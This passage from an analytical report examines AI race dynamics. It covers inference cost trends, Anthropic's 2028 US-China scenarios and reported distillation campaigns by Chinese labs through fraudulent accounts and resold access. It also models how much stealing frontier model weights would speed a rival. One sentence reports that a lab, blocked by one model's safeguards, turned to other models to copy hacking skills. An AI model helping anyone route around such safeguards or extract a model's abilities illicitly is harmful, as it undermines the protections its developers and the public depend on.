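The usual reply is that inference quickly gets cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, in *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, estimate that its efficiency improves three to ten times a year, after trying to exclude the effects of cheaper hardware and market competition. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). If efficiency improves three to ten times a year, a follower would need four to eight months to make up for having half the chips, and one to two years to make up for having a tenth. That would help a good deal in a race lasting several years,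 but much less in AI 2027, where OpenBrain has a better model within a month or so of the theft.

Most of these savings also come from new models, so a stolen model would miss them. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports prices for 2025 and 2026. The price of a given quality of AI fell by about half each year, but the price of the same model fell by only about 10 percent. Prices also reflect competition, so the cost of running a model may have fallen faster than its price. The cost of completing a task stopped falling because newer reasoning models used more tokens.

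A thief could get more ability from its chips by compressing the stolen weights or by training a smaller model on the stolen model's outputs. The leader can do the same with its own models and might gain just as much. Dean expects OpenBrain's best model to shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming far more capable.

Shrinking a model also saves less bandwidth than the reduction in size suggests. By Dean's figures, OpenBrain gets only 1.5 times as many tokens from the same bandwidth with a model one-fifth the size. In his early-2027 example, working memory already accounts for 60 percent of what the chips read, and shrinking the weights doesn't reduce that part. A thief short of fast memory might therefore gain more from methods like MiniMax's, which reduce the working memory the chips have to hold, than from a model with fewer parameters.

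## Anthropic's 2028 scenarios: copying a model through its outputs

A rival can copy part of a model's ability without stealing the weights if it trains its own model on the other model's answers, which is called *distillation*. In May 2026, Anthropic argued that the United States could be one to two years ahead of China in 2028 if it cut Chinese companies off from American chips and stopped them from distilling American models. Otherwise, the lead might be only a few months.

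In late 2026 most measured gaps were between three and seven months. A Chinese company would therefore gain fairly little time by stealing a model that was already on sale. An unreleased model would be worth more, because outsiders can't get the outputs they would need to distill it.

### Two scenarios for 2028

The futures in Anthropic's *2028* (2026) differ mainly in what the American government does. In the first, it tightens export controls, acts against chip smuggling, stops Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres, and curbs distillation. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China doesn't match the best models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the government leaves these routes open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China partly makes up for the gap by adopting AI faster.

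Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, but doesn't show how this would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. At the growth rates that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, better algorithms and more training compute together multiply effective compute by 15 each year. At that rate, China would be roughly 10.6 months behind if it had an eleventh of America's compute and both countries knew the same algorithms.

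The lead would be longer if Chinese companies had to make all their own algorithmic progress. With an eleventh of the compute and a compute elasticity of 0.4, a four-month gap in May 2026 would grow to about 19 months by May 2028. Anthropic's range is therefore plausible, but more chips alone wouldn't quite produce it. American methods would also have to spread more slowly through papers, open models and researchers changing jobs, and the paper's proposals do little to slow that spread.

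Anthropic would benefit commercially from the policies it proposes. It competes with Chinese companies that sell cheaper models, and it wants the government to limit their access to chips, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad. This doesn't make the forecast wrong, but much of the public evidence on distillation also comes from Anthropic. The ChinAI newsletter's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of treating its beliefs about that competition as beyond question.

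The paper never mentions theft of weights. It uses "illicit model access" to mean distillation and the use of American models, through accounts that break the rules, to help with Chinese AI research.

### How distillation differs from theft

The model that learns from the other's answers is called the *student*. Answers that include the reasoning make better training material, so American companies now hide or summarise much of that reasoning. A company can also have the stronger model write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts. Developers routinely distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones.

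The copier has to supply the student, the model that is trained on the outputs, and a small student learns less. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on R1's outputs. On a set of mathematics problems, R1 scored 97 percent, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 94 percent, and one with 7 billion scored 93 percent. The gaps were wider on difficult science questions, where the three models scored 72, 62 and 49 percent respectively.

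In the formula from the first section, theft makes the follower's model equal to the leader's, while distillation only brings it closer. How close depends on the base model the follower has enough compute to train. Anthropic says that Chinese companies need a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively, so a shortage of chips still limits the quality of the follower's model.

But distillation is much easier to repeat than theft. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during a distillation campaign by MiniMax, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Copying every release would limit how far a follower could fall behind, as repeated weight theft would, but the follower would have to train a new student model each time.

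A distiller also runs the leader's model on the leader's chips, whereas a thief has to run it on its own. Fake accounts are therefore useful for research as well as for collecting training data. The leader can close the accounts, but in practice others replace them. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market in which Chinese customers buy access to Anthropic's Claude for 70 to 90 percent below the official price. Some resellers then sell records of their customers' conversations with Claude to Chinese AI companies. Uren expects American efforts to stop this market to have little effect, since students, programmers and hobbyists also pay for the service.

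### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) was accusing seven companies.

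| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, over 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million, over 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, over 20 days in March and April |
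| SenseTime | – | No figure; bought transcripts from resellers |

Not all of these exchanges became training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and Moonshot's customers saw Claude's answers under the Kimi name. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

Three American security agencies made similar accusations on 8 September, saying that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) names the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

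Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as saying that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop it. Anthropic had launched Fable only on 9 June, and American export controls kept customers from using it for part of the time between the two releases. Moonshot could have used Fable's outputs late in K3's training, but it would hardly have had time to build the whole model around them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had also distilled OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*.

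In the main public reply, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's commerce ministry said that the accusations lacked evidence and that American companies distil Chinese models too. It also said that the accusers had ignored the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. In September the ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique and threatened countermeasures against any sanctions, according to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the same newspaper published Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

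The ministry is right that Americans train on Chinese models. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used outputs from Kimi K2.5 to train its Inkling model. But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for anyone to use, so nobody needed fake accounts to get its outputs.

Large-scale distillation probably took place. The American agencies support Anthropic's account, and Anthropic also cites a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" the country's AI companies depend on. It is less clear how much distillation helped those companies.

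### How much distillation helped

Neither the American agencies nor Anthropic measured how much of Chinese AI progress came from distillation, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out. Epoch AI's tentative, independent estimate is that distillation could let a company get close to the best models' general abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

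Olmo 3 and OpenAI's smaller models are part of the evidence. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one of the methods used to build it, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in training text. OpenAI's smaller models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time. The smaller models do worse, though, on tests that require a lot of knowledge.

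A comparison between a Chinese and an American model gives a similar result. In data from Epoch AI, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on an index that combines many tests, and GPT-5, released almost six months earlier, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about 11 times as much training compute, although its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. If algorithms improve three- to tenfold a year, six months of progress would explain a factor of about two or three. The remaining factor of roughly four to seven would come from distillation and everything else that made Moonshot more efficient.

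The amount of data doesn't seem to limit distillation. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion, or about 7,700 per exchange. At that length, half a million exchanges would supply the 4 billion tokens, and Alibaba's 151 million would supply over a trillion.

Copying answers also can't replace the rest of training. A model usually needs large-scale practice by trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task, so the follower still has to build practice tasks and pay for the computing. Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect told MarketWatch that worries about distillation were largely overblown because it is only a small part of training. But that small part can still matter a lot if it teaches the model skills that would cost much more to develop from scratch.

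Claude may also have helped the Chinese companies directly with research. Anthropic says that Alibaba used it to work on model designs and training tasks, and that SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. The scale was small compared with AI 2027. At 7,700 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day would equal the output of about 1,200 of OpenBrain's 300,000 AI researchers.

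### Gaps measured in 2025 and 2026

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated from a testing company's scores that on 3 December 2026 the best model with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. A chart by yaroslavvb in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, based on the same company's scores, puts the gap at nearly ten months in December 2024 and at two to three and a half months more recently. On Epoch AI's index, the gap was about three months in October 2025 and averaged four months between January and May 2026.

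The average gap between countries is longer. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, open or closed, have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

Gaps are also longer on some specialised tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026, and the gap in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly at about seven. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

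Some of this difference may come from developers preparing their models for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. So the three-month figure may make the follower look closer than it is.

These gaps look more like Anthropic's second scenario than its first. They are surprisingly small given how much less compute Chinese companies have. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, was also surprised that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead, according to a summary by 4o4-ai.

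One explanation is that the followers get most of their algorithms from the leaders. At the growth rates given earlier, a follower with a tenth of the compute would stay about ten months behind if it learned every new method immediately. If distillation also cut the compute it needed by a factor of three to five, the gap would fall to between three and five months, which is close to the gap measured on the general tests.

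At an elasticity of 0.4, the same follower would fall another seven months behind every year if it had to do all its own research. The small gaps are therefore weak evidence that a follower with few chips could keep up by itself. They could also mean that the elasticity is lower than 0.4, or that smuggled and rented chips give Chinese companies more compute than the spending figures suggest.

Anthropic argues that fast Chinese progress doesn't show that export controls have failed, because distillation can explain it. That is reasonable, but it makes the policy hard to judge, since a small gap between American and Chinese models could mean either that the controls don't work or that distillation is making up for them. It would be better to test whether the gap widens once American companies make distillation harder.

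### What stolen weights would add

If a company can already get within three months of a released model, stealing that model's weights saves it about three months. The gain could be larger, because the company would also get abilities that the tests don't measure and distillation doesn't transfer.

The gap between a follower and the leader's best internal model is usually longer than the gap between their public models. It equals the public gap, plus the time the leader holds its newest model before release, minus the time the follower holds its own. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 and launched Fable, a model of the same class with more safeguards, in June. A follower whose public model was three months behind Fable would therefore have been at least five months behind Anthropic's internal models, unless it also had a better unreleased model.

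By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the public. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because of Fable's safeguards and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. By the end of September, Anthropic was nonetheless warning that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking, according to Ruberry. Keeping Mythos private may have held China back in hacking by only about six months. If so, stealing the weights in April would have saved a thief roughly that much time.

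A short gap matters more when the AI R&D progress multiplier is rising fast. The table shows how many times greater the follower's multiplier would be if it caught up with the leader by stealing a model.

| Gap that the theft closes | Multiplier doubles every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
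| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's multiplier doubles about every three months in the first half of 2027. At that rate, a follower only three months behind could double its research speed by stealing the leader's weights. If the multiplier took a year to double, closing the same gap would make research only about 20 percent faster, and a company might prefer to keep distilling.

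Blocking distillation would make theft more tempting, because it would leave Chinese companies further behind. Anthropic's first scenario is the clearest case. If China had an eleventh of America's compute and was 12 months behind, then stole the leading model and got it running a month later, it would take about another 18 months to fall 12 months behind again, assuming an elasticity of 0.4. A government that followed Anthropic's advice on chips and distillation would also need to protect the weights, or a single theft could undo much of the lead for more than a year.

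## The AI Futures Model: recomputing the follower's speed

The multipliers in AI 2027 came largely from judgement. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model, a set of equations that calculates the speed of AI research from a company's chips, staff and AI systems. In these equations, a shortage of chips slows a thief more than it does in the scenario. A thief with the leader's model and half its compute would progress at a little under 60 percent of the leader's speed. Six months after the theft it would be about three months behind, compared with two in the scenario.

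The thief does worse because it needs chips to train its next model as well as to do research. But many of the inputs are guesses, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether AI was speeding up research much.

### How chips become progress

The AI Futures Model rates an AI system by its *effective compute*, which is the computing used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms:

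effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

A company can therefore build a better system with more chips or with better algorithms. To find better algorithms it has to run experiments, and for those it needs both chips and people or AIs to write the code. The company splits its chips in fixed proportions between training, experiments and AI coders. Its output of experiments is

experiments = [α × C^(0.65ρ) + (1 − α) × L^(0.5ρ)]^(1/ρ)

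C is experiment compute, L is coding labour, and α sets the weight of each. The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 represent diminishing returns, so doubling the chips gives about 1.57 times as much useful experiment compute, and doubling the coders gives about 1.41 times as much useful labour. The median estimate of ρ is −0.155. A negative ρ means that chips and coders can't fully replace each other, so adding coders alone eventually stops helping. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a similar equation with a ρ of −0.2 and finds that even unlimited AI labour would speed up progress only about thirtyfold.

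Coding labour consists of many tasks, and the tasks that AI can't yet do limit the gain from automating the others. This is one reason the AI Futures Model gives a smaller speedup than AI 2027 did for AIs that can do most coding but not all.

*Research taste* is skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results. It multiplies the value of every experiment:

research effort = research taste × experiments

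growth rate of software efficiency = research effort / (software efficiency)^β

The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. In the default settings, the best researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. AI systems gain taste as their effective compute grows, and they replace the human researchers whose taste they exceed.

The forecast has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, until an *automated coder* can replace a company's whole coding staff. In the second, AI matches the research taste of the best human researcher and can do all AI research by itself. In the third, it improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or runs into limits. Coding matters less in the later stages, because the company already has more coders than it can keep busy with the chips it has for experiments.

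### The same AI model with half the chips

Whoever steals the leader's weights gets its research taste, its coding ability and the benefit of all its training so far, but no more chips and few of its algorithms.

Suppose AI does all the coding and the thief has half of the leader's chips, divided in the same way, so it has half the experiment compute and half the coders. Its output of experiments is then between 64 percent (0.5^0.65) and 71 percent (0.5^0.5) of the leader's, whatever the values of α and ρ. Taste is equal, so research effort falls by the same fraction. The compute elasticity of research is therefore between 0.5 and 0.65, higher than the 0.4 that Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed for AI 2027. The elasticity can be lower while people still write some of the code, because having fewer chips doesn't reduce the number of human coders.

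The thief also has fewer chips for training. To match the leader's next model, it needs either more time or better algorithms than the leader used, and better algorithms are harder to find. If both companies' progress settles into a steady pattern, the equations combine the two effects into a single elasticity:

overall elasticity = (e + β) / (1 + β)

Here e is the elasticity of research effort. If e is 0.6 and β is 1, the overall elasticity is 0.8. If improvements never got harder to find, β would be 0, and the training shortage would add nothing. If they got harder very quickly, the overall elasticity would approach 1, and half the chips would mean half the speed.

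Simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Model give similar results. A company with a tenth of the research and training compute takes about six times as long to get from one level of AI to the next, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times. This corresponds to an overall elasticity of 0.78 (range 0.54 to 0.90). With half the compute, the company would move at 58 percent of the normal speed (range 53 to 69 percent).

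This modified version suits a theft well. In it, a company that loses chips keeps its best model and continues training it, as a thief with a finished model would at first. But the company never has to train a new model from scratch. A thief that had to would be slower, because it would have to repeat the leader's training with fewer chips.

Growth in compute also affects the follower's speed. With Kokotajlo's settings, the automated coder arrives in 2030, but if a company's experiment and training compute stopped growing at the start of 2027, the coder would arrive in 2039. The length of the delay depends heavily on when growth stops, but the result suggests that a thief cut off from new chips would fall behind much faster than one whose supply grew as quickly as the leader's.

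### Six months after a theft

The table below applies these results to a single theft. In the base case, the thief steals the leader's newest model, needs one month to get the copy running, and has half the leader's compute. The overall elasticity is 0.8, and the leader's pace of progress doubles every six months. Each of the other rows changes one of these assumptions, except the last, which is a comparison without theft. The figures are this report's calculations, not outputs of the AI Futures Model.

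| Assumption changed | Thief's speed after six months, compared with the leader's | Thief's lag after six months |
|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | 40% | 3.1 months |
| Compute: equal to the leader's | 89% | 1.0 months |
| Compute: one quarter | 20% | 4.4 months |
| Compute: one tenth | 9% | 5.2 months |
| Elasticity: 0.4 | 59% | 2.2 months |
| Elasticity: 0.55 | 51% | 2.6 months |
| Elasticity: 0.9 | 37% | 3.3 months |
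| Time to get the copy running: none | 43% | 2.6 months |
| Time to get the copy running: three months | 35% | 4.3 months |
| Leader's pace: constant | 57% | 3.1 months |
| Leader's pace: doubles every three months | 28% | 3.1 months |
| Stolen model: one month old | 36% | 4.1 months |
| Stolen model: three months old | 28% | 6.1 months |
| No theft, six months behind at the start | 21% | 8.6 months |

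The lag comes from a short formula. If the stolen model is a months old, the thief needs d months to get it running, and r is its speed relative to the leader's at the same stage (0.57 in the base case), then

lag after six months = a + d + (1 − r) × (6 − d)

The thief's share of compute changes the result most. Reducing its compute from equal to the leader's to a tenth of it increases the lag from one month to more than five. The age of the stolen model comes next, since each month of age adds a month to the lag. Each month spent getting the copy to run adds only about 0.6 months, because the thief loses the progress it would have made in that time.

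The elasticity is uncertain, but raising it from 0.4 to 0.9 adds only 1.1 months to the lag of a thief with half the compute. The elasticity matters more over a longer period. The thief falls back to six months behind after about 13 months in the base case and after about 22 months with an elasticity of 0.4.

If the thief keeps improving its copy, the leader's acceleration doesn't change the lag, because the thief goes through the same stages as the leader, with the same help from AI at each stage, only more slowly. If the thief instead kept using the unimproved copy for its research, the lag would be about 3.5 months, or 3.8 months if the leader's pace doubled every three months.

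The leader's acceleration changes how much progress the lag contains. Suppose the leader was working at three times human-only speed at the time of the theft. A lag of 3.1 months would contain about 12 months of human-speed progress if the leader's pace doubled every 12 months from then on, and about 27 months if it doubled every three.

AI 2027 puts DeepCent two months behind OpenBrain with half the compute. With the stolen weights alone, DeepCent could get that close only if the elasticity were near the bottom of the simulated range and it got the copy running almost immediately, but the scenario allows a month for that. Under the newer equations, the spies inside OpenBrain therefore probably contributed more than the scenario's multipliers implied, perhaps closing a month of the gap.

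A real Chinese project would have done worse than DeepCent in late 2026. If it had pooled all the Huawei and rented chips counted earlier, it would have had a little over a third of OpenAI's compute and a lag of about 3.8 months. With Huawei's chips alone, it would have had a fifth of OpenAI's compute and a lag of about 4.6 months.

Two simplifications favour the thief. The first is applying the overall elasticity from the start, although it describes a steady pattern that takes time to develop. At the beginning, halving the training chips halves the training speed. If that lasted all six months, the lag would be 3.5 months.

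The second is more serious, because the table assumes that the thief's algorithms are as good as the leader's. If algorithms become three to ten times more efficient each year, methods that are six months old need 1.7 to 3.2 times as much compute for the same result. A thief with those older methods and half the chips would at first improve the stolen model at only 16 to 29 percent of the leader's pace, then speed up as the model helped it find better methods. A spy who supplied the leader's current methods could spare the thief most of this slow start, so weights and algorithmic secrets are worth more together than separately.

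On the other hand, the table assumes that the thief learns nothing from the leader after the theft. With a tenth of the compute and an elasticity of 0.8, a company that worked alone would fall another ten months behind every year. Chinese companies have not fallen behind that quickly. Published research and distillation help them now, and would still help them after a theft.

### Whether AI was speeding up research in 2026

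The table doesn't show how much the theft speeds up the thief's research. That speedup depends on the AI R&D progress multiplier. If the leader's model makes research only 10 percent faster than it would be without AI, stealing the model can speed up the thief's research by at most 10 percent.

Google DeepMind came close to that view in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for that model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating parts of the work with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational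 investment.

A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different impression. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

Both statements could be true. AI can contribute to every new model without making the whole process much faster, if the slowest steps still depend on chips or people. The lab also released several models between the two statements, and AI may have helped more with the later ones. But the October finding is better evidence on the multiplier, at least for the period it covers, because it came from a formal assessment. The November remark came from an executive who had new products to promote and gave no measurement.

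METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the effect of a better model directly. In a pilot for its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight working hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, the newer Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

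This is the comparison that matters to a thief, which already has one model and wants to know what a better one would add. A speedup of 1.8 on one task would not make a whole company 1.8 times as fast. The measurement covered only the time people spent working, not the time they spent waiting for chips, and a company short of chips spends more time waiting. The trial was also a small first test of the method, on a single task that suits AI well because a program's running time is easy to measure.

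An earlier analysis by METR (2026) deals with another gap, between faster coding and faster research. It uses this formula:

researcher speedup = [b × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(σ − 1))

Here b is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI, and g is how many times faster AI makes the coding. σ measures how easily extra code can substitute for other work, such as planning and reading results. Suppose coding took half the time and AI makes it ten times as fast. If σ is 0.5, meaning code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers become 2.3 times as productive. If σ is 2, they become 5.5 times as productive. Nobody knows which value is right for AI research, so METR tests a range. Even if we knew exactly how much AI speeds up coding, estimates of how much a stolen coding model would help would therefore still vary widely.

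### TasteVal: getting more from each experiment

*TasteVal* tests research taste, which a thief would also gain. It gives an AI model a research problem, such as choosing the training data for a small language model, and lets it propose experiments. A second AI, the same one in every run, writes the code and reports the results, which separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at coding. The test has eight problems, and each attempt gets 40 hours on a single H100.

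For comparison, 24 people with experience in this kind of research tried the same problems with the same AI coder. At least two of them attempted each problem, and the best attempt at each became the human standard. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

The score is the computing time the best expert needs to reach a result, divided by the computing time the AI needs to reach the same result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so it needed less than half the expert's computing time. The 95 percent range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results varied widely between problems. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

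The trend may matter more than the score. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models, meaning how quickly they reach a good result, has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

Stealing such a model would speed up the thief's research. If the thief's experts would have taken 23 weeks to run a series of experiments, a model with a score of 2.3 could reach the same result in ten weeks on the same chips. But the leader also has the model, and gets the same speedup on twice as many chips. In the equations of the AI Futures Model, taste multiplies both companies' research effort by the same number, so it doesn't change the ratio set by their chips.

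A score of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same chips, which is different from needing half as many chips. A longer run leaves time to learn from each experiment before choosing the next one, while a larger cluster only runs more experiments at once. A thief therefore can't assume that good taste makes up for a proportional shortage of chips. Every attempt in the test used one chip, so the test didn't measure how much research slows when a company has fewer chips.

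A thief would have to keep its copy up to date. If efficiency keeps doubling every three months, a thief that is 3.1 months behind, as in the base case, uses its experiment compute about half as efficiently as the leader does. This is in addition to the disadvantage of having fewer chips. All the models in the test were generally available, so a rival with access could use their taste without stealing them.

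The test probably overstates AI's ability in some ways. Every problem came with a quick and reliable way to score progress, which real research often lacks. When *TasteVal* hid the scoring method on four problems, two models' scores fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. None of the 540 final answers it classified contained a truly new component. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The best experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored gains smaller than that variation, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did this.

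One of the main uncertainties in the AI Futures Model is whether better taste alone, with no new chips, could make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. This happens in 51 percent of simulations with Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026, and in 88 percent with the rate of improvement from *TasteVal*. The median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. This result rests on two strong assumptions: that the trend in *TasteVal* continues, and that AI gets better at choosing which problems to work on as fast as it gets better at choosing experiments. If both held, the leader's research speed would double more quickly, and a three-month lag would contain far more progress.

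### What the forecasters have revised

The AI Futures Model puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the forecast behind AI 2027 did. With Lifland's median settings, the AI coder that AI 2027 expected in early 2027 arrives in December 2031. About two of the five years come from estimating a smaller speedup from AI that can't yet do all the coding, and from counting diminishing returns properly. Lower estimates of how fast AI will improve at long tasks add about a year, and lower estimates of the growth in chips and staff add about another.

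The last year comes from counting experiment compute as an input to better algorithms. The earlier timelines model counted only research labour, so it could not have distinguished a thief with few chips from a leader with many. Most of the revision came from better modelling rather than new evidence about AI. The AI Futures Project warns that many of the settings are still intuitive guesses.

A researcher at METR has since built a simpler version with deliberately conservative assumptions. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) predicts that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research by late 2032 and that research output will be 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. The dates are similar to Lifland's, but the two models share much of their structure, so the agreement is only weak evidence for either.

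Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he still expected roughly the events of AI 2027, perhaps taking a year or two longer, but with the leading company holding a smaller lead than OpenBrain does in that scenario. A smaller lead makes theft less valuable. In the base case, if a company six months behind steals the leader's newest model, half a year later it is 5.4 months further ahead than it would have been without the theft. A company three months behind gains 2.4 months.

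Lifland discussed the scenario again in August 2026 on the AI safety podcast AXRP, after the group had published a newer scenario, AI 2040. In the episode, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he still included the theft among the main events in his summary of the older story, because it turns a race that China was losing badly into a close one.

He also explained why the story and the forecasts don't fully match. The group finished most of its compute forecast early and built the story around it. By the time it finished forecasting how fast research would accelerate, changing the story would have been a lot of work, so it made few changes. This may be why DeepCent's share of the world's chips is consistent throughout AI 2027 but its multipliers are not.

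The time from automated coding to superintelligence matters as much to a thief as the date when automated coding begins. In AI 2027, this period lasts about a year. When the AI Futures Model came out, Kokotajlo's median was a year and a half and Lifland's was two years, after both had adjusted the results for factors missing from the equations. Suppose a thief with half the leader's compute steals the automated coder on the day it is ready, takes a month to get it running and never steals again. With an elasticity of 0.8, the thief reaches superintelligence 10 months after the leader if the leader takes one year, 14 months after if the leader takes a year and a half, and 19 months after if the leader takes two years.

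The slower forecasts therefore make a single theft less decisive, but neither forecaster is confident in them. Lifland points out that companies with plenty of AI labour could move to research that needs fewer experiments, which would help a thief with few chips. Kokotajlo suspects that a later start could lead to a faster finish, because companies will have so many chips by then. If the leader took only six months, the same thief would finish about five months behind.
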